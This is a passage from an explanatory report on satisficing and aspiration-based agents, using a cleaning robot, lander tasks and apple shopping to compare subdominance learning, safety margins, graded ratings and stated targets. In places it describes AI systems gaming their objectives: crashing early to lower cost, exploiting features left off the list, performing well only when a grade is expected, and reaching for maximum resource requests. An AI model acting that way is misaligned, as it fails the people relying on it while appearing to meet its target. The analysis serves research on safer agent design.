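The learner sums the penalties over the features, averages over the demonstrations, and uses reinforcement learning to minimize the result. The penalty for a feature reaches zero only when the robot beats the demonstration on that feature by a margin of 1/α_k. Training also adjusts the slopes α_k.

Suppose a lander has two cost features, its distance from the pad and its wobble. Both slopes are 0.5, so the margin is 2. The lander touches down at a distance of 4 with a wobble of 3.

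| Demonstration | Distance | Wobble | Robot's penalty for distance | Robot's penalty for wobble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 0 |

Whoever gave demonstration A will accept the robot's landing because it is better on both features, though it doesn't yet beat A's wobble by the full margin. Whoever gave demonstration B might reject it, for example if they care only about distance and insist on less than 3.5, which B achieves and the robot doesn't. If the robot improves to a distance of 1 and a wobble of 2, all four penalties are zero.

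The improved landing is better than either demonstration because the robot had to beat A's wobble and B's distance at once. This is the main difference from Spencer and colleagues' penalty, which is zero anywhere inside the acceptable set. Here, a demonstration stops influencing training once the robot beats it by the margin, so the target comes from the best parts of the best demonstrations.

The share of demonstrations that still have an influence at the end of training also gives a guarantee about new demonstrations. If 10 out of 100 do, the robot should on average be acceptable by the standards behind at least 90% of new demonstrations. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible policy and that the achievable combinations of features form a convex set, and neither is certain with a neural network.

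#### How well it works

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from a mediocre program. They also tested it on landings by human players who weren't experts. The table gives average scores on the tasks' true reward functions, which the learners weren't given. The last column shows results for a version that learned its own cost features from demonstrations labelled only as acceptable or unacceptable.

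| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Subdominance, given features | Subdominance, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 70 | 198 | 200 |
| Landing | 113 | 164 | 268 | −269 |
| Landing, human players | 173 | −75 | 193 | −487 |
| Hopping | 858 | 671 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Running | 686 | 1,283 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walking | 891 | 526 | 1,688 | 2,592 |

With the given features, the method beat the average demonstration every time. But a method that learns a cost function from ranked demonstrations did better at hopping, scoring 2,657.

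The researchers also counted how often the robot was no worse than a demonstration on every feature, and divided this by how often one demonstration was no worse than another on every feature. With the given features, the ratio ranged from 1.03 for landing to 2.64 for balancing the pole. On the landing task, the robot was therefore guaranteed to be acceptable only slightly more often than a randomly chosen demonstration, even though it scored far higher.

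The version with learned features is closest to the cleaning robot's situation, because an owner with a stop button supplies only two labels. It did well on four of the tasks. On the landing task, it was "acceptable" on the listed features but failed to do the task. Its ratio of 2.24 was the highest of any method, but its average score of −269 was worse than the worst of the 100 demonstrations.

A fault described in the paper's appendix may be responsible. Costs add up over time, so a robot can lower its total by ending a run early. Suppose every step costs 10 until the lander succeeds. A demonstration that takes four steps costs 40, a slower success costs 60, and a crash after three steps costs only 30, so the learner prefers the crash. The researchers' remedy is to add the cost of the missing steps to short runs, but the designer has to notice the problem first.

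#### What the designer has to know

The theorem holds only if the list of features includes everything the demonstrator cares about. If the cleaning robot's list has dust and time but not noise, it can beat all of its owner's demonstrations on both by scrubbing loudly at night.

The designer must also know whether more or less of a feature is better. An owner may like some polish on the floor but not so much that people slip, so neither more nor less polish is always an improvement. The designer could use the distance from the ideal amount as the feature, but would then have to know the ideal amount.

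An owner who never cleans provides no demonstrations, but the robot might instead use its own runs that she accepted. The theorem also applies to those runs if she was paying attention. The robot would then keep trying to beat its own best work by a margin, and would push every listed feature as far as it could.

### Aiming for a target range

Aspiration-based agents avoid this kind of push because they don't maximize or minimize anything about the outcome. They come from SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. A user gives the agent a target, such as keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering GDP, and the agent tries to meet it.

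Telling an agent to stay within a range is stricter than satisficing. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* points out that an agent told to reach at least some level would "still be happy to maximize". A cleaning robot told to reach a cleanliness level of at least 4 may scrub to 10 and wear out the floor, whereas one told to stay between 6 and 8 may not.

The post explains the algorithm with a household robot that shops for apples, which come in packs of three. The robot can buy one or two packs at the market, so if it walks there, it can bring home 3 to 6 apples. Public transport gets it there in time only two times out of three, so it can average 2 to 4 apples that way. If it stays at home, it gets none.

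Suppose the target is an average of 2.5 apples. The robot can mix an action that would fall short with one that would overshoot. For example, it could stay at home one time in six and otherwise walk and buy one pack of three, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. It could also just take public transport, because the averages it can achieve that way include 2.5. If it arrives, it raises its target to 3.75 to make up for the times it doesn't arrive, and buys two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise. Adjusting its target as it goes always gives the robot the right average, provided its model of the world is correct and the target is achievable.

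*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. The user can then ask for a cleanliness of 6 to 8 and a noise level below 3 without saying how to trade one against the other. Many plans usually meet the target, so the agent can choose cautiously among them. It might prefer actions with predictable results, or ones close to what a person would do, much as RIFT stays close to an earlier policy.

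Like Jeon and colleagues' definition of satisficing, a target for the average lets good results offset bad ones. In the post's example, an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature could meet the target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The designers therefore add criteria such as low variance. Choosing at random among the acceptable plans may help too, but only if harmful plans are rare among them.

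These agents are also a long way from practical robots. The guarantee of Dima and colleagues covers finite environments in which no situation recurs, and the agent needs a model of its environment. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* requires a hand-coded decision algorithm, which rules out running the whole agent on one large neural network. Heitzig has since also worked on agents that do maximize a metric, though softly, and that explicitly try to empower people (Heitzig and Potham, 2025, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*).

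### A satisficing robot under a satisficing owner

If the owner accepts anything above 4 and the robot stops trying at 4, the effects of that tolerance may compound. In the drift model, an owner's threshold falls whenever the work is worse than she expects. A satisficing robot would always deliver exactly the threshold, which makes it fall as fast as it can without her ever stepping in. Long jobs have a similar problem. If an overseer accepts each of ten steps when it is 95% likely to be right, and errors are independent, the whole job comes out right only about 60% of the time.

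The case for a satisficing robot is that its measure of quality is probably wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent whose objective omits some things its user cares about, when resources are limited. Under certain conditions, pursuing that objective hard enough drives the omitted things to their minimum. A robot rewarded only for cleanliness will eventually sacrifice quiet, electricity and the varnish to remove the last speck of dust, but it may do little damage if it stops at a cleanliness of 6.

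Simulations in *Aspiration-based designs* show when an agent does better by stopping short of the plan it ranks highest. The agent divides a household's budget among goods, using faulty estimates of how much the household values each. When the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 3, the top-ranked plan was still the best choice on average. When they were off by a factor of about 20, true quality rose until about the 950th of 1,000 plans, ranked from lowest to highest, and then fell sharply. An agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were could probably have avoided the fall.

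This supports stopping short of the very top, but not stopping at the lowest level the owner will tolerate. Even with the worse estimates, the best stopping point was around the 95th percentile. A robot that stops at the 30th percentile because nobody objects avoids over-optimization but also loses most of the benefit.

Limiting what an agent can gain doesn't always make it well behaved either. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned a bounded reward for relieving simulated needs, such as the need to explore. Some also had an action that reset those needs directly. Training succeeded in 71 of 80 runs without that action, but in only 2 with it.

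An episode without success could earn at most 0.75, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some successful route earned more. The agents apparently failed because the learning algorithm got stuck on the easy reward. In one set of runs, subtracting 0.1 each time an agent used the action restored success in every run. Language models can have trouble with bounded goals too. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports failures resembling runaway maximization on tasks modelled on biology and economics.

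A robot that stops short of maximizing its measure of quality seems worth having if that measure is poor, but the level at which it stops should be well above its owner's tolerance threshold. A designer can try to achieve this by adding a safety margin, using ratings or asking the owner what she wants. The calculations for these methods are this report's own, not published findings.

### A safety margin

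The simplest approach is to have the robot estimate the threshold and aim above it, say at 6 when the estimate is 4. The designer has to make this an explicit target, because a heavier penalty for being stopped improves quality very little.

The owner doesn't have to do anything new. The extra work takes time, uses electricity and makes noise, and she gains nothing from it if she really is indifferent above 4.

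A margin can also stop her standards from drifting. In the drift model, she tolerates work up to 1 below what she expects. If the robot delivers work 0.5 above her current threshold, her expectation still falls from 8 to 6.5 in thirty rounds, but a margin of 1 keeps it at 8. But the robot can't see her threshold move, so it is safer to fix the target at the start than to keep re-estimating the threshold and lowering the target to match.

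A margin fails mainly because the robot may not know what counts as better work, since interventions don't rank acceptable work. If the owner only stopped the robot over crumbs in the past, its score will mostly measure crumbs, and a margin will make it collect more of them while grease builds up around the stove. The owner may then not consider a score of 6 an improvement.

### Graded ratings of accepted work

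The robot could learn what better work looks like by asking its owner to grade some of the floors she has left alone. If it cleans every day and she grades one floor in twenty from 0 to 10, she gives about 18 grades a year. She has to inspect those floors properly, but that is far less work than grading every one.

These few grades can reveal differences in quality that a thousand times she didn't intervene could not. Suppose her grades for floors of the same quality have a standard deviation of about 1.5, and she grades nine floors from each of two routines. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7. That is small enough to easily distinguish a routine worth 9 from one worth 5, but not one worth 7.5 from one worth 7.

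Grades also give the robot a reason to improve that doesn't fade as stops become rare. In the earlier model, each unit of quality takes one unit of effort. If each point on a grade earns the robot w units and one floor in twenty is graded, another unit of quality earns it w/20 on average. If w is above 20, the robot gains by improving all the way to 10. If w is 10, quality rises only from 5.2 to 5.3. The graded floors must be chosen at random and the robot must not be able to predict them, or it will clean well only when it expects a grade.

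A satisficing owner may give every acceptable floor a 7. If she grades relative to what she expects, as the people who trained virtual dogs partly did, her grades will fall as the robot improves. Photographs of floors at fixed levels of cleanliness would give her a steadier standard.

A robot can also read too much into a small sample. In another simulation in *Aspiration-based designs*, an agent reconstructed a person's preferences from a slightly noisy ranking of 20 random outcomes, then picked the outcome it predicted to be best out of 1,000. Its choice was among the worst fifth about a quarter of the time, slightly more often than if it had picked at random. The cleaning robot would do better using grades to choose between routines it has already tried than inventing a new one that it predicts will earn a 10.

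Some of the owner's effort could go to floors where the robot is most likely to be mistaken. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a hand-written reward function. People compare the behaviour that function produces with that of a reference policy, and the method corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high. By analogy, the owner could look most closely at the floors the robot rates highest.

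### Stating the aspiration level

The owner could also tell the robot that she hopes for 7 and will step in below 4. The robot would then know that her silence at 5 means she tolerates the work, not that she is satisfied with it.

She can say this in a moment, but she may need longer to work out what she means. She has to set a level for each goal she cares about and update the levels when guests are coming or the baby is asleep.

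*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) handles several goals by maximizing one and setting minimum levels for the rest. It applies this to a language model as it writes, for example by making answers as helpful as possible while keeping a harmlessness score above a threshold. The score runs from −36 to 0, and another AI model judged over 90% of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, which suggested −12 as a threshold. In one test, the method beat an earlier one by 22.3% in how often a judge rated its answers at least as helpful. But the threshold applies to the expected score, so a very harmless possible answer can offset a harmful one.

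Stating a level has no effect on a robot whose training only penalizes stops. The designer has to reward the robot for getting closer to 7, which requires a measure of quality, such as her grades.

*Misaligned by Design*, a working paper on machine classifiers, finds that building people's trade-offs into training can weaken a classifier's incentive to learn. In the cases it examines, engineers got better results by training without the trade-offs and adjusting the predictions afterwards. If this carries over to robots, the cleaning robot should learn to tell a 5 from a 9 before it learns that its owner wants a 7.

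A level of 7 can also keep the robot from doing better. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) recommends giving a satisficing algorithm a target because it then spends less time exploring. But a robot that stops exploring at 7 may never find the routine that is worth 9 and takes no more effort. If the owner asks for 9.5 instead and the robot can't reach it, the robot may never settle on a routine.

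Telling the robot the tolerance threshold may lead it to treat 4 as the target. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports a similar effect among AI agents that shared a limited resource and had been told to maximize everyone's welfare. When they needed less than the maximum request, they asked for exactly the maximum in 2 of 256 cases if they couldn't see it and in 16 of 256 if they could. None asked for the maximum when the instructions also told them to request only what they needed. An owner who mentions the threshold should therefore make clear that 4 isn't what she is asking for.
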